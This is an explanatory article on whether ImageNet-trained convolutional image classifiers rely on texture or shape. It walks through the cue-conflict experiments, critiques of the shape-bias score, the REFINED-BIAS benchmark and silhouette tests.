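# Shape bias and texture bias in convolutional image classifiers, and what they explain about failure outside the training distribution

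## What shape, texture and distribution shift mean for an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "tabby cat" or "canoe". Shape bias is a classifier's tendency to identify an object by its outline and the arrangement of its parts. Texture bias is the tendency to identify it by its surface, such as fur, scales or brickwork. People mostly go by shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, reported that the standard classifiers of the time went by texture, and labelled a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant. The finding drew attention because it seemed to explain why the same classifiers were very accurate on ordinary photographs but failed on noisy photographs, drawings and paintings that people recognise at once. Much of the later research is about whether texture bias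 really causes these failures.

### From pixels to a class

The classifiers in the early work were convolutional neural networks. Such a network receives a photograph as a grid of pixels, with three numbers for each pixel. Its first layer has a set of small filters, each a grid of weights, often 3 pixels by 3. The network slides each filter across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the pixel values underneath, adds up the products and sets any negative sum to zero. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs, such as a vertical edge or a spot of orange. Because the filter's weights are the same at every position, a pattern produces the same response wherever it appears in the image.

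The next layer does the same to the first layer's feature maps, so its filters can respond to combinations, such as two edges that meet at a right angle. Every few layers, a pooling step shrinks the maps. In VGG-19, pooling keeps only the largest value in each 2 × 2 block. Stacking layers and pooling both widen the receptive field, which is the region of the input image that can affect a given unit (one position in one feature map). In VGG-19, the receptive field is 3 × 3 pixels in the first layer, 5 × 5 in the second, 6 × 6 after pooling and 10 × 10 in the layer after that. By the last layers, it is as wide as the image.

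During training, an algorithm runs labelled photographs through the network and, after each batch, adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. No one specifies which features the filters should detect, so they can come to detect outlines, fur or anything else that separates the classes in the training photographs.

Those photographs usually come from ImageNet, a collection of web images that people have sorted into categories. The common version has 1,000 categories, about 1.3 million training images and 50,000 validation images for testing. The standard network is ResNet-50, which has 50 layers with weights and belongs to a family that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. Each block of a ResNet computes a correction and adds it to the block's input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Networks of this kind, up to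 152 layers deep, won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest. Near its end, ResNet-50 averages each feature map over all positions, and a final layer turns the averages into one score per class. This matters for the dispute over shape because the averages retain how strongly each feature occurred but not where it occurred, so the network can detect the arrangement of an object's parts only through units whose receptive fields span several parts.

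Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the highest-scoring class is correct. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the five highest-scoring. The ordinary ResNet-50 tested by Geirhos and colleagues reached 76.13% top-1 and 92.86% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet's validation images. Part of the gap between the two comes from categories that few people could tell apart, such as Norwich terriers and Norfolk terriers.

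### Texture, and how style transfer uses it

Texture here means image content whose statistics stay roughly the same from place to place. Two squares cut from a photograph of gravel contain the same mix of edges, greys and grain sizes, even though their pixels don't match exactly. Two squares cut from a portrait lack this similarity, since one may show an eye and the other a cheek.

Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015), in *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks*, turned this idea into a measurement. They ran an image through VGG-19 and computed, for each pair of feature maps in a layer, how far the two are active at the same positions. If $F^l_{ik}$ is the value of feature map $i$ at position $k$ in layer $l$, the layer's Gram matrix has the entries

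$$G^l_{ij} = \sum_k F^l_{ik}\,F^l_{jk}$$

Suppose a layer has two feature maps and four positions. Map 1 responds to dark stripes and has the values (2, 0, 2, 0). Map 2 responds to orange and has the values (1, 0, 3, 0). Then $G_{11} = 4 + 4 = 8$, $G_{22} = 1 + 9 = 10$, and $G_{12} = G_{21} = 2 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 3 = 8$. Shuffling the positions in the same way in both maps, to (0, 0, 2, 2) and (0, 0, 1, 3), only reorders the terms in each sum, so the matrix does not change. It still shows that stripes and orange coincide, but not where. If instead the orange moves off the stripes, so that map 2 becomes (0, 1, 0, 3) while map 1 keeps its original values, $G_{11}$ and $G_{22}$ do not change but $G_{12}$ drops to 0. The first two cases could both be tiger skin, but the third could not, even though it has just as much orange and just as many stripes.

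To check that these Gram matrices capture a texture, Gatys and colleagues adjusted the pixels of a white-noise image until its matrices matched those of a source image. The results were almost indistinguishable from the originals when the sources were natural textures. An ordinary ImageNet photograph produced a jumble that kept local pieces of the photograph but lost its overall layout, and matching more layers made the pieces larger. The procedure failed when the network had random weights instead of trained ones.

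They also trained a linear classifier to name objects from the Gram matrix of VGG-19's last pooling layer alone. It reached 87.7% top-5 accuracy, against 88.6% for the full network. This shows that a classifier can do without a map of where the network's highest-level features occur. It doesn't show that surface texture is nearly enough for ImageNet, because the features themselves can cover large areas. Calculated from VGG-19's layers, the receptive field of a unit at that depth is 268 pixels wide, and the input images were 224 pixels across. A single entry in the Gram matrix could therefore, in principle, respond to a whole dog.

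Researchers still use the Gram matrix to describe texture. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) computes it for several networks.

Later in 2015 Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) put the same matrix to another use in *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*. Their method, style transfer, redraws one image (the content) with the local feature statistics of another (the style). It again begins with white noise and changes the pixels so as to lower a total loss:

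$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{content} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{style}$$

The content term is the squared difference, position by position, between the feature maps of the new image and the content photograph in one fairly deep layer, so it preserves the photograph's layout. The style term is the squared difference between Gram matrices in five layers from shallow to deep, and it does not constrain the layout. Raising $\alpha$ relative to $\beta$ makes the photograph clear and the brushwork faint, while lowering it leaves hardly any of the photograph visible. With a cat as the content and elephant skin as the style, the method produces a cue-conflict image, which has the shape of one class and the texture of another.

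Gatys and colleagues warned that content and style cannot be completely disentangled, and that usually no image exactly matches both the content of one image and the style of another. Cue-conflict images have the same problem, so they may keep some of the cat's own fur and lose some of its outline.

### Silhouette, global shape and local shape

"Shape" can mean several things. The silhouette is an object's outer contour, all that remains when the object is filled in with black. Geirhos and colleagues use "object shape" more broadly, for all the contours that describe the object's three-dimensional form, including inner ones. Global shape is the overall outline and the arrangement of the parts, while local shape is the contours and parts that fit inside a small patch of the image, such as an eye or a wheel rim.

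Local shape and texture can be hard to tell apart. A picture packed with bottles side by side has roughly the same statistics everywhere, so it is a texture by the definition above, even though each bottle in it has a shape. Geirhos and colleagues used pictures of this sort as the "textures" of man-made objects. A network that classifies such a picture as "bottle" may well have recognised the shape of each bottle.

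*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) uses a different distinction, between global structure and everything a small patch can reveal, including colour. In two of its examples, AlexNet, an older and shallower convolutional network, mistook an Afghan hound for a mop, probably because of the fur, and a stethoscope for a hook, probably because of the curve. The paper counts both cues as local patterns, although fur is texture and a curve is local shape. Evidence that a network relies on local cues therefore does not establish that it relies on texture, and two studies can seem to disagree about "shape" when they differ only in how they classify local shape.

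### What the out-of-distribution test sets change

Accuracy on ImageNet's validation images is in-distribution accuracy, because those images were collected in the same way as the training images. Test images that come from a different process are out-of-distribution (OOD). The term covers very different changes, some of which don't change texture. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on Street View photographs of shop fronts in the United States, Mexico and Canada. Error rates roughly doubled on shop fronts in France, where architecture and storefront designs differ.

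Five test sets come up again and again in the work on shape and texture. For ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images, from sensor noise and motion blur to fog and JPEG compression, each at five severities. Objects, poses and backgrounds stay the same, and in most cases fine detail suffers first. Accuracy on such images is corruption robustness. The usual score compares a classifier $f$ with AlexNet on each corruption $c$, summing the error rates $E$ over the severities $s$:

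$$CE^f_c = \sum_{s=1}^{5} E^f_{s,c} \Big/ \sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{AlexNet}_{s,c}$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is a network's error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's, averaged over the 15 corruptions. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that its error rate on corrupted images was, on average, about 77% of AlexNet's, not that it misclassified 77% of them. ResNet-50 also makes far fewer errors on clean images (23.9% against 43.5%), so much of this advantage comes from better accuracy in general. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative score, which subtracts each network's clean error first, and found negligible change from AlexNet to the ResNets.

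ImageNet-Sketch removes colour and texture and leaves lines. Wang and colleagues searched the web for black-and-white sketches of all 1,000 ImageNet classes and removed the wrong ones by hand. The dataset has 50 images per class, including flipped and rotated copies where there were too few sketches. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is 12.0% on the sketches and roughly 56% on the ImageNet validation photographs.

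ImageNet-R has 30,000 renditions of 200 classes, such as paintings, embroidery, origami, tattoos and plush toys. ImageNet's annotators were told to collect only photographs, so the training set lacks these kinds of pictures. Hendrycks and colleagues found that ResNet-50 misclassified 63.9% of the renditions and 7.9% of ordinary photographs of the same classes. The renditions can differ from photographs in shape as well as texture, since a cartoon elephant has different proportions from a real one. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) describes ImageNet-Sketch as semantically a subset of ImageNet-R, which is a reason not to count good results on both as independent confirmations.

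ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs selected to be hard for classifiers. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs of 200 classes, deleted those that ResNet-50 models classified correctly, and chose clear images from the rest by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the filter and 80 reached the final set. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, scores about 2%, while the team estimates that people score about 90%. Some of the errors the team noticed suggested reliance on colour and texture, but others came from backgrounds, as when a classifier predicts "shovel" because of snow in the picture.

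Stylized-ImageNet changes texture most directly. Each picture is redrawn in the style of a random painting, so the outline mostly survives but the texture no longer predicts the class. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet gets 16.4% top-5 accuracy on it, according to Geirhos and colleagues, who built the dataset chiefly for training.

### What researchers believed before 2018

The term "shape bias" comes from research on children. In 1988 the psychologists Barbara Landau, Linda Smith and Susan Jones gave an unfamiliar object an invented name and asked children which other objects had the same name. By about the age of two, children chose the object of the same shape over one of the same material or size. Kucker, Samuelson and colleagues, including Smith, reviewed thirty years of such work in *Reproducibility and a Unifying Explanation*. They concede that the first experiment was too small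 by today's standards, but judge the effect robust across later studies.

Their review also complicates the comparison with machines. Very young children seem to recognise things first by distinctive parts, such as a duck's bill or a car's wheels, and to grasp whole three-dimensional shapes later. Both children and adults also rely on shape more when they guess which things belong to a new category than when they deal with a familiar one. The cue-conflict test uses categories the network has already learned, so "shape bias" refers to rather different tasks in people and in networks.

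The common account was that networks assemble shapes from edges. To recognise a car, early layers detect edges, middle layers detect wheels and windows, and late layers detect the whole car. Geirhos and colleagues call this the shape hypothesis and quote versions of it from 2015 by Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and by Yann LeCun and colleagues. Some evidence supported it. Visualisations of features in the higher layers often showed object parts, and Jonas Kubilius and colleagues had concluded in 2016 that networks' representations of shape reflect human shape perception.

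Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, adapted the children's task to Inception, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each trial used three photographs, a probe and two candidates. For example, one probe was a silver tuning fork, and its candidates were a black tuning fork (same shape) and a silver guitar capo (same colour). The probe took the label of the candidate whose features in the network's last layer were more similar to its own, and the shape bias was the share of probes that took the shape match's label. The shape bias was 0.68 on 50 triples of photographs from Smith's field of research and 0.97 on 30 triples from the web.

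The score was less stable than those two figures suggest. Ritter and colleagues trained 15 copies of the network that differed only in their random starting weights. On the psychologists' photographs, the copies' scores averaged 0.628 with a standard deviation of 0.049, and the differences were not reliably related to accuracy. The triples were also designed to test shape against colour rather than texture, so a network could score as strongly shape-biased and still call a cat with an elephant's skin an elephant.

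## Tests on images whose shape and texture disagree

In an ordinary photograph of a cat, both the outline and the fur indicate "cat", so a correct label does not reveal which of them the classifier used. Geirhos and colleagues first removed texture by turning photographs into black silhouettes and line drawings, which the networks classified much less accurately than people did. But a network trained only on photographs may fail on a line drawing simply because everything about the image is unfamiliar, so the result is hard to interpret. The team therefore made images whose statistics are closer to those of photographs, but in which the shape belongs to one class and the texture to another.

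### The cue-conflict experiment

The team started with 160 photographs of single objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 categories: cat, dog, bear, elephant, bird, car, truck, bicycle, boat, airplane, chair, clock, bottle, knife, oven and keyboard. They added 48 texture pictures, three per category, and kept only pictures that all four networks in the study classified correctly. They then used style transfer, with an object photograph as the content and a texture picture as the style, to make 1,280 of the 7,680 possible combinations, five for every pairing of a shape category with a texture category. The analysis excludes the 80 images whose shape and texture came from the same category, such as a bicycle with bicycle texture, which leaves 1,200.

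Ten people each saw all 1,280 images in a dark booth, which took 47 minutes. In each trial, they first fixed their gaze on a small square for 300 milliseconds. Then the image appeared, for 200 milliseconds according to the paper's appendix and 300 according to its main text, and a burst of visual noise replaced it. The noise limits feedback processing in the brain, which brings human vision closer to a network's single forward pass. Participants then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons in a four-by-four grid. The neutral instructions were to click on the category they saw and guess if unsure, with no right or wrong answers.

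Four networks trained on ImageNet classified the same images. Their outputs cover 1,000 classes, so the team mapped those classes onto the 16 categories, counting "tabby cat" as "cat", for example. The table shows how the answers split between shape and texture, leaving out those that matched neither category.

| Observer | Chose shape | Chose texture |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
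| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The texture bias also appeared in the much deeper ResNet-152, the very compact SqueezeNet, and a ResNet-101 trained on Open Images, a different collection of photographs.

Two control groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. One group, told to ignore the texture and click on the shape, gave almost the same answers as the neutral group, which suggests that people go by shape without being asked. The other group, told to ignore the shape and click on the texture, was slower (a median of 942 milliseconds against 828) and still leaned heavily towards shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) reanalysed this second group's answers in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* and found that only 14.2% named the texture category correctly, where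 blind guessing would give 6.25%. The group's difficulty could mean that people can hardly help seeing shape, as Geirhos and colleagues concluded, or equally that many of the textures were unrecognisable. The second possibility matters for much of the later criticism.

### How the score works

Let $S$ be the number of images that a classifier labels with the shape class, and $T$ the number that it labels with the texture class. Then

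$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{S}{S+T}$$

and a network with a score below 50% counts as texture-biased. Hermann and colleagues trained their own ResNet-50 and reported both parts of the fraction. It chose the shape class for 11.7% of the images and the texture class for 48.4%, so its shape bias is 11.7 / (11.7 + 48.4) = 11.7 / 60.1, or 19.5%. Out of 1,200 images, that comes to about 140 shape answers, 581 texture answers and 479 answers that match neither. The score ignores the last group, which is 40% of the test.

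The shape bias score leaves out images on which the network recognises neither the shape nor the texture. Many of them are hard for everyone, as Geirhos and colleagues noted, and a measure of preference should not penalise a network for failing to recognise anything. But this means the score does not reflect how much the network recognises. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, give the example of a model that gets the shape right on 8% of images and the texture on 2%. Its shape bias is 8 / 10, or 80%. A model that gets the shape right on 80% and the texture on 20% also scores 80%, though it recognises ten times as many shapes.

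Shape bias can also rise because a model gives fewer texture answers, even if it recognises no more shapes. If Hermann's ResNet-50 kept its 11.7% of shape answers and its texture answers fell to 11.7%, its shape bias would climb from 19.5% to 50%. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in an OpenCLIP model, a large network trained to match images with their captions. Blurring the test images raised the model's shape bias from 60% to 96%, the human figure, without any change to the network. Its accuracy on a wider set of distorted images fell from 78% to 72%. These problems would matter less if every study published $S$ and $T$ next to the ratio, as Hermann and colleagues did.

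People in the original experiment may have received a blurrier image than the networks did, with less of the texture in it. When an image appears for 200 milliseconds, the optics of the eye and the first stages of visual processing remove much of its fine detail. Wolff and colleagues compared published measurements of human contrast sensitivity at that duration with blurs of different widths. The closest match was a blur of about 2.5 pixels, the same width that brought the OpenCLIP model to 96%. Wolff and colleagues did not test longer viewing times, so how much of the gap between people and networks this explains is unknown.

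### Texture across the whole picture

Style transfer paints the texture over the entire image, including the originally white background. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that this favors texture, because a convolutional network pools local evidence from all positions. ResNet-50 averages each of its final feature maps over the whole image, so a patch of elephant skin beside the cat counts as much as a patch on the cat. The network therefore finds evidence for the elephant everywhere in the image, but finds evidence for the cat along its contours.

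In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) tested how the background of cue-conflict images affects the shape-bias score. They masked it out, leaving, for example, a textured cat on a plain ground, and tested 86 models with a version of the score that adjusts for accuracy. Shape bias rose consistently and substantially. For ordinary networks, masking the background raised the score about as much as training on stylised images did on the unmasked test. Masking did not change the objects' shapes, so they conclude that the score is poor evidence for the quality of a network's shape representation.

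The mask probably does help shape, since an outline is easier to see against white than against more of the same skin, but this defence of the experiment implies that the original images made the outline hard to see. A stronger defence is that people saw the same texture-covered backgrounds and still chose the shape, so people and networks do differ on these images, whatever the cause.

Geirhos and colleagues had also run a control that kept the texture inside the object. They filled silhouettes with pieces of texture pictures and showed them to 32 more people, who again went by shape. The networks had a weaker texture bias than on the style-transfer images, which is consistent with the complaint about backgrounds. But the team considered the filled silhouettes harder to interpret because they do not separate shape and texture cleanly. A filled silhouette of a cat has no eyes or whiskers,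 and the texture inside it may contain recognisable parts of another object.

### Testing networks as psychologists test children

Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) ran a more gradual version of the background test in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. They noted that the cue-conflict experiment differs greatly from the studies of children that the term "shape bias" comes from. In those studies, the texture stays within the object, the object is new to the child, and the child picks between two candidates instead of naming a category.

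Their procedure was nearly that of Ritter and colleagues, with texture in the place of colour: each trial had an anchor image, a candidate that shared only its shape and a candidate that shared only its texture. For each image they recorded the activity of the network's second-to-last layer as a long list of numbers. They then computed the cosine similarity between the anchor's list and each candidate's, a measure that is high when two lists have similar proportions. With $a$, $s$ and $t$ for the lists of the anchor, the shape match and the texture match, the network made a shape decision if

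$$\frac{a \cdot s}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert s\rVert} > \frac{a \cdot t}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert t\rVert}$$

and a texture decision otherwise. Every trial counts, so the 40% of images that the original score leaves out cannot distort the result.

In the first experiment, the team faded the background texture of the original cue-conflict images to white in six steps, using 33,600 triplets per step. With the background intact, the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 made shape decisions on 2% of trials, fewer than in the original test. As the background faded, every model made more shape decisions. On a fully white background, the vision transformers (networks that cut the image into patches and exchange information between all the patches) made shape decisions on 70 to 80% of trials, as did a convolutional network trained on video from a camera on one young child's head. A ResNet-50 trained without labels,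 using a method called DINO, came close to 100%. The ordinary ResNet-50 barely passed 50%, and only at the last step.

The change came from the images rather than the new procedure. When Tartaglini and colleagues repeated the experiment with the original classification method on all the models trained on labels, they found a very similar pattern.

A ResNet-50 with random weights also looked strongly shape-biased in this experiment, so apparent shape bias in this test need not come from training. Two images counted as a shape match only if they came from the same source photograph, so their outlines coincided almost pixel for pixel, and even an untrained network can register that overlap. The team therefore ran a second experiment in which they shrank the objects and moved them to random positions. All the models still chose shape more often than texture at every size, although the matching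 outlines were still exact copies of each other.

The third experiment was the most similar to the tests on children. It combined 16 simple invented shapes with 16 photographed textures, none of them tied to an ImageNet category, and used 57,600 triplets in each condition. When the shapes were small and aligned, every model preferred shape. This preference weakened in most models as the shapes grew, and at the largest sizes some models preferred texture. When the shapes were placed at random positions, the untrained ResNet-50's share of shape decisions fell to about 50%, as expected. The trained ResNet-50 made more shape decisions, which showed that training on ImageNet had made the network somewhat more responsive to shape.

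Networks tested roughly as children are tested tend to prefer shape, but how strongly depends on object size. With the familiar objects aligned, the standard ResNet-50 chose shape on at least 90% of trials when they were a fifth of their original size, but on only slightly more than half at full size. The study shows more firmly that one network can go from choosing shape 2% of the time to just over 50% when only the background changes. It doesn't explain why the same background affects people so little. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that networks may struggle to separate an object from its background, in which case part of the "texture bias" would be a failure to find the object.

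### What the texture pictures contain

Eleven of the 16 categories are man-made objects, whose "textures" were often pictures filled with copies of the object. Burgert and colleagues give the examples of a boat rendered in "chair texture" and an airplane in "clock texture", where the contours and colours of the chairs and clocks survive the style transfer. A network that classifies the airplane as a clock may be responding to the rim and hands of a small clock in the background, which are local shape features. When they suppressed one cue at a time in their experiments, convolutional networks depended more on local shape than on texture.

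Kim and colleagues looked for the same leak statistically. For each class, they compared how well models recognised the shape and texture cues in the cue-conflict images with how well they recognised plain silhouettes and edge drawings. If the cues were clean, recognition of the shape cue should correlate with recognition of both silhouettes and edge drawings, and recognition of the texture cue with neither. Instead, the shape cue correlated mainly with the edge drawings and hardly with the silhouettes, while the texture cue correlated somewhat with the shape images.

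Geirhos and colleagues deliberately and openly defined texture to include such crowds of objects. Under that definition, the experiment supports the claim that networks favour repeated local content over the one large object in the picture. The images do not support the stronger popular summary that networks see surfaces where people see shapes.

Hermann and colleagues raise the related concern that the test images are not independent of the kind of model being tested, because style transfer computes its textures with a network trained on ImageNet. VGG-16, which is similar to the VGG-19 network that Gatys and colleagues used for style transfer, had the lowest shape bias of the four networks originally tested. This is consistent with the concern but does not prove it, since both VGG networks may have a stronger texture bias than the others.

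### Cues that nobody can recognise

A preference between two cues means little if an observer can make out only one of them. The original team tried to avoid this by choosing object and texture pictures that all four networks recognised, but a cue that is clear in its source picture can still be lost when the two are combined. Kim and colleagues give the examples of a keyboard hidden by elephant skin and a bear hidden by clocks. Style transfer has no setting that makes the two cues equally strong.

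In a web survey, Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both the shape class and the texture class of cue-conflict images. The participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture 42%. Their agreement with one another, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is full agreement), was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, so besides missing the intended texture, people disagreed about what it was.

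These figures cast some doubt on the 95.9%, because people can't choose a texture they can't identify. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose a person recognises the shape with probability 0.78 and the texture with probability 0.42, independently, names whichever one they recognise, and tosses a coin if they recognise both. They recognise only the shape on 0.78 × 0.58 = 45% of images, only the texture on 0.22 × 0.42 = 9%, and both on 33%. Their shape bias would be (45 + 16.5) / (45 + 9 + 33), or about 71%, even with no preference for shape. If they recognise textures only 14.2% of the time, as in the group that had to answer by texture, the same calculation gives 89%.

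The real figure is higher than both, so some preference for shape remains. The size of that preference depends on the reason for the 14.2%, which the published data do not establish. If people failed to name the textures because the shapes got in the way, the failure is evidence of a strong shape bias. If the textures could not be recognized in a fifth of a second, most of the difference between 50% and 95.9% could come from the images rather than from a preference for shape.

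### The answers on offer

People answered by clicking on small pictograms that resemble silhouettes. Tartaglini and colleagues suggested in 2022 that these icons may have nudged people towards shape, particularly when they saw both a cat and an elephant and had to decide what the question meant. Burgert and colleagues make the same objection. In their own study they replaced the icons with 16 words in alphabetical order and added a "not clear" button, but their images had one cue suppressed and contained no conflict. The objection is therefore plausible but untested. The obvious way to settle it is to show people the original images with word buttons, which would be cheap.

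Networks faced a different restriction, since only the 16 categories counted as answers. Kim and colleagues describe a network that ranks "rabbit" first for an image and "cat" second. Rabbit is not on the list, so the test records "cat", and the network can seem to have recognised a cat's shape even though its top answer was "rabbit". Across ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, restricting the answers from all 1,000 classes to the 16 categories raised the share of cue-conflict images on which the top answer matched the shape from 4% to 20%. The share on which it matched the texture rose from 21% to 30%.

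Lifting the restriction to 16 categories makes the networks look more texture-biased, not less, because the restriction added more shape answers than texture answers. In Kim and colleagues' figures, ResNet-50's texture preference is 0.78 with 16 categories and about 0.81 with all 1,000 classes. People also had only 16 categories to choose from, so the restriction kept their comparison with the networks even in that respect.

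### REFINED-BIAS, a test with one cue per image

In March 2026, Kim and colleagues published a replacement called REFINED-BIAS. They define texture as a pattern that repeats consistently within patches of different sizes, and shape as geometric structure that does not repeat, either the overall outline or a distinctive part. Under these definitions, a crowd of clocks no longer qualifies as a clean texture cue.

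The dataset has 20 classes. People recognise ten of them mainly by shape, such as clock, hourglass and iPod, and the other ten mainly by surface, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral. Each class has 300 images, most of them from the web. For a shape image, a segmentation program cuts out the object, a blur suppresses the texture inside it, and the remaining contours become white lines on black. For a texture image, the program cuts patches of four sizes from inside the object, away from its edges, and rearranges them so that no outline or grid is visible. The team then removed faulty images by hand, but their main results were the same when they later skipped this step.

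Each image contains one cue, so nothing conflicts. The score uses the position of the correct class in the network's full ranking of 1,000 classes. If $r_i$ is the rank of the correct class for image $i$, and there are $N$ images of one kind, the sensitivity to that cue is the mean reciprocal rank:

$$\text{Sens} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{r_i}$$

Suppose that a network ranks the correct class 1st, 2nd, 4th and 100th on four shape images. Its shape sensitivity is the mean of the reciprocal ranks, (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.01) / 4 = 0.44. On four texture images the correct class comes 1st, 1st, 2nd and 10th, so its texture sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.65. Plain accuracy would count both 2nd and 100th place as failures, while this measure scores them 0.5 and 0.01. Texture preference is the texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, here 0.65 / 1.09, or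 0.60. The benchmark reports both sensitivities as well as the preference, so readers can tell a network that recognises almost nothing from one that recognises a great deal, even if their preferences are equal.

Shape and texture are much easier to identify in the new images. In a survey of 66 people, kappa was 0.98 for shape and 0.80 for texture, compared with 0.73 and 0.29 for the old set. Accuracy on the new set was 99% for shape and 87% for texture. The comparison slightly favors the new set, because its raters had to identify only one cue per image while raters of the old set had to separate two, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

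On these images the standard ResNet-50, the network through which texture bias became well known, has a texture preference of 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. By this measure it favors neither shape nor texture. (The sensitivities that Kim and colleagues list, 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, give a texture preference of 0.50.)

To check the REFINED-BIAS benchmark, Kim and colleagues compared a plain ResNet-50 with 31 others that differ only in how they were trained. They sorted the training methods into five families. They expected four to raise shape preference, for instance by distorting textures during training, and the fifth, adversarial training, to favour neither cue. Adversarial training teaches a network to resist tiny, deliberately chosen changes to the pixels. The REFINED-BIAS results matched all five predictions, while the cue-conflict results matched only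 one. The cue-conflict test showed no significant effect for methods designed specifically to promote shape, and a very large shift towards shape for adversarial training.

This check is weak because it counts agreement with the team's expectations as success. Someone who believes that adversarial training does make networks rely on shape would count the same result against the new benchmark. The team's view has some independent support, since adversarial training also raised the cue-conflict score without improving performance on the visual anagrams of Doshi and colleagues, which rearrange the same pieces into two different objects. A simpler check that doesn't depend on such beliefs uses a network limited to patches 9 pixels wide. This network should be almost insensitive to overall shape, and on REFINED-BIAS its shape sensitivity is 0.05 and its texture sensitivity is 0.72.

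The choice of classes is a more serious limitation. Kim and colleagues hand-picked the 20 classes for being easy to recognise from one cue. When they repeated the check with classes that lack such a cue, adversarial training had a significant effect but none of the four shape-promoting families did. They conclude that a reliable test needs distinctive classes. The benchmark therefore describes networks on classes where their behaviour is most clear-cut, such as hourglass and strawberry, and the typical ImageNet class may be nothing like these.

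The shape images and the texture images also show different classes, so the texture preference of 0.49 compares how well ResNet-50 recognises clocks from their contours with how well it recognises strawberries from their surface. A different choice of classes could raise or lower that figure without any change in the network. White lines on black also look very different from photographs, the problem that led Geirhos and colleagues to use style transfer. Ordinary convolutional networks name 46% of the shape images correctly, far better than on the old set but still well below the 63% they reach on the texture images. Kim and colleagues add that contours may miss an object's three-dimensional form, and that completely removing traces of shape from texture remains an open problem.

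### Winning a conflict and being needed

The figures of 0.77 and 0.49 are compatible because they measure different things. A network might recognise objects equally well from shape alone and from texture alone, yet still classify by texture whenever the two disagree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) states the general limitation that a conflict test measures which cue dominates when cues disagree, not how much ordinary recognition depends on each cue.

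A network can have a shape bias of 0% and still recognize a cat by its outline alone. Suppose a network adds up points for each class. A cat's outline adds 3 points for "cat", a cat's fur adds 4, elephant skin adds 4 for "elephant", and no other class ever gets more than 1. A cat with elephant skin gets 3 points for "cat" and 4 for "elephant", so the network always chooses the texture class and its shape bias is 0%. If the fur of an ordinary cat is blurred until it adds nothing, the outline still adds 3 points and the answer is still "cat". If the outline added only half a point, the shape bias would also be 0%, but the network would fail once the fur was blurred away.

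A texture answer also does not show that the network failed to register the shape. Hermann and colleagues could read the shape class out of the hidden layers of networks that answered by texture most of the time. A conflict test can establish a difference in behaviour under stated conditions. Shown the same 1,200 images, people usually answered by shape, while ImageNet-trained convolutional networks usually answered by texture. Determining whether such a network would do worse on a photograph that has lost its texture, or its shape, requires tests on images without conflicting cues.

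## Tests that remove shape or texture from the image

Researchers can test whether a network needs texture by removing the texture from images and measuring how much the network's accuracy drops. The drop is hard to interpret because every known way of removing one cue also changes the image in other ways.

### Silhouettes, outlines and glass animals

Early silhouette tests gave similar results but were interpreted in opposite ways. Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity*, tested networks on coloured drawings of everyday objects. Accuracy was 80 to 90% on the drawings, about 70% without colour and about 40% on black silhouettes. They concluded that networks trained on photographs become sensitive to shape. Geirhos and colleagues found that their networks did as well on greyscale photographs as on coloured ones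 but poorly on silhouettes and edge drawings, and took this as a sign that networks depend on texture. An accuracy of 40% fits both views because it is far below human accuracy but far above what a network could reach with no information about shape.

Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, tested AlexNet and VGG-19 on images with texture removed in several ways. They counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the network's top five. On 20 photographs of glass figurines, such as a glass goose or a glass piano, VGG-19 got two right and AlexNet none. On 40 outline drawings, VGG-19 got two right and AlexNet one. VGG-19 ranked "envelope" first or second for 14 of the outlines, perhaps because thin black lines on white resemble writing on an envelope. On 40 black silhouettes the two networks did far better,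 with 20 and 15 correct. People easily recognised the objects in all three sets.

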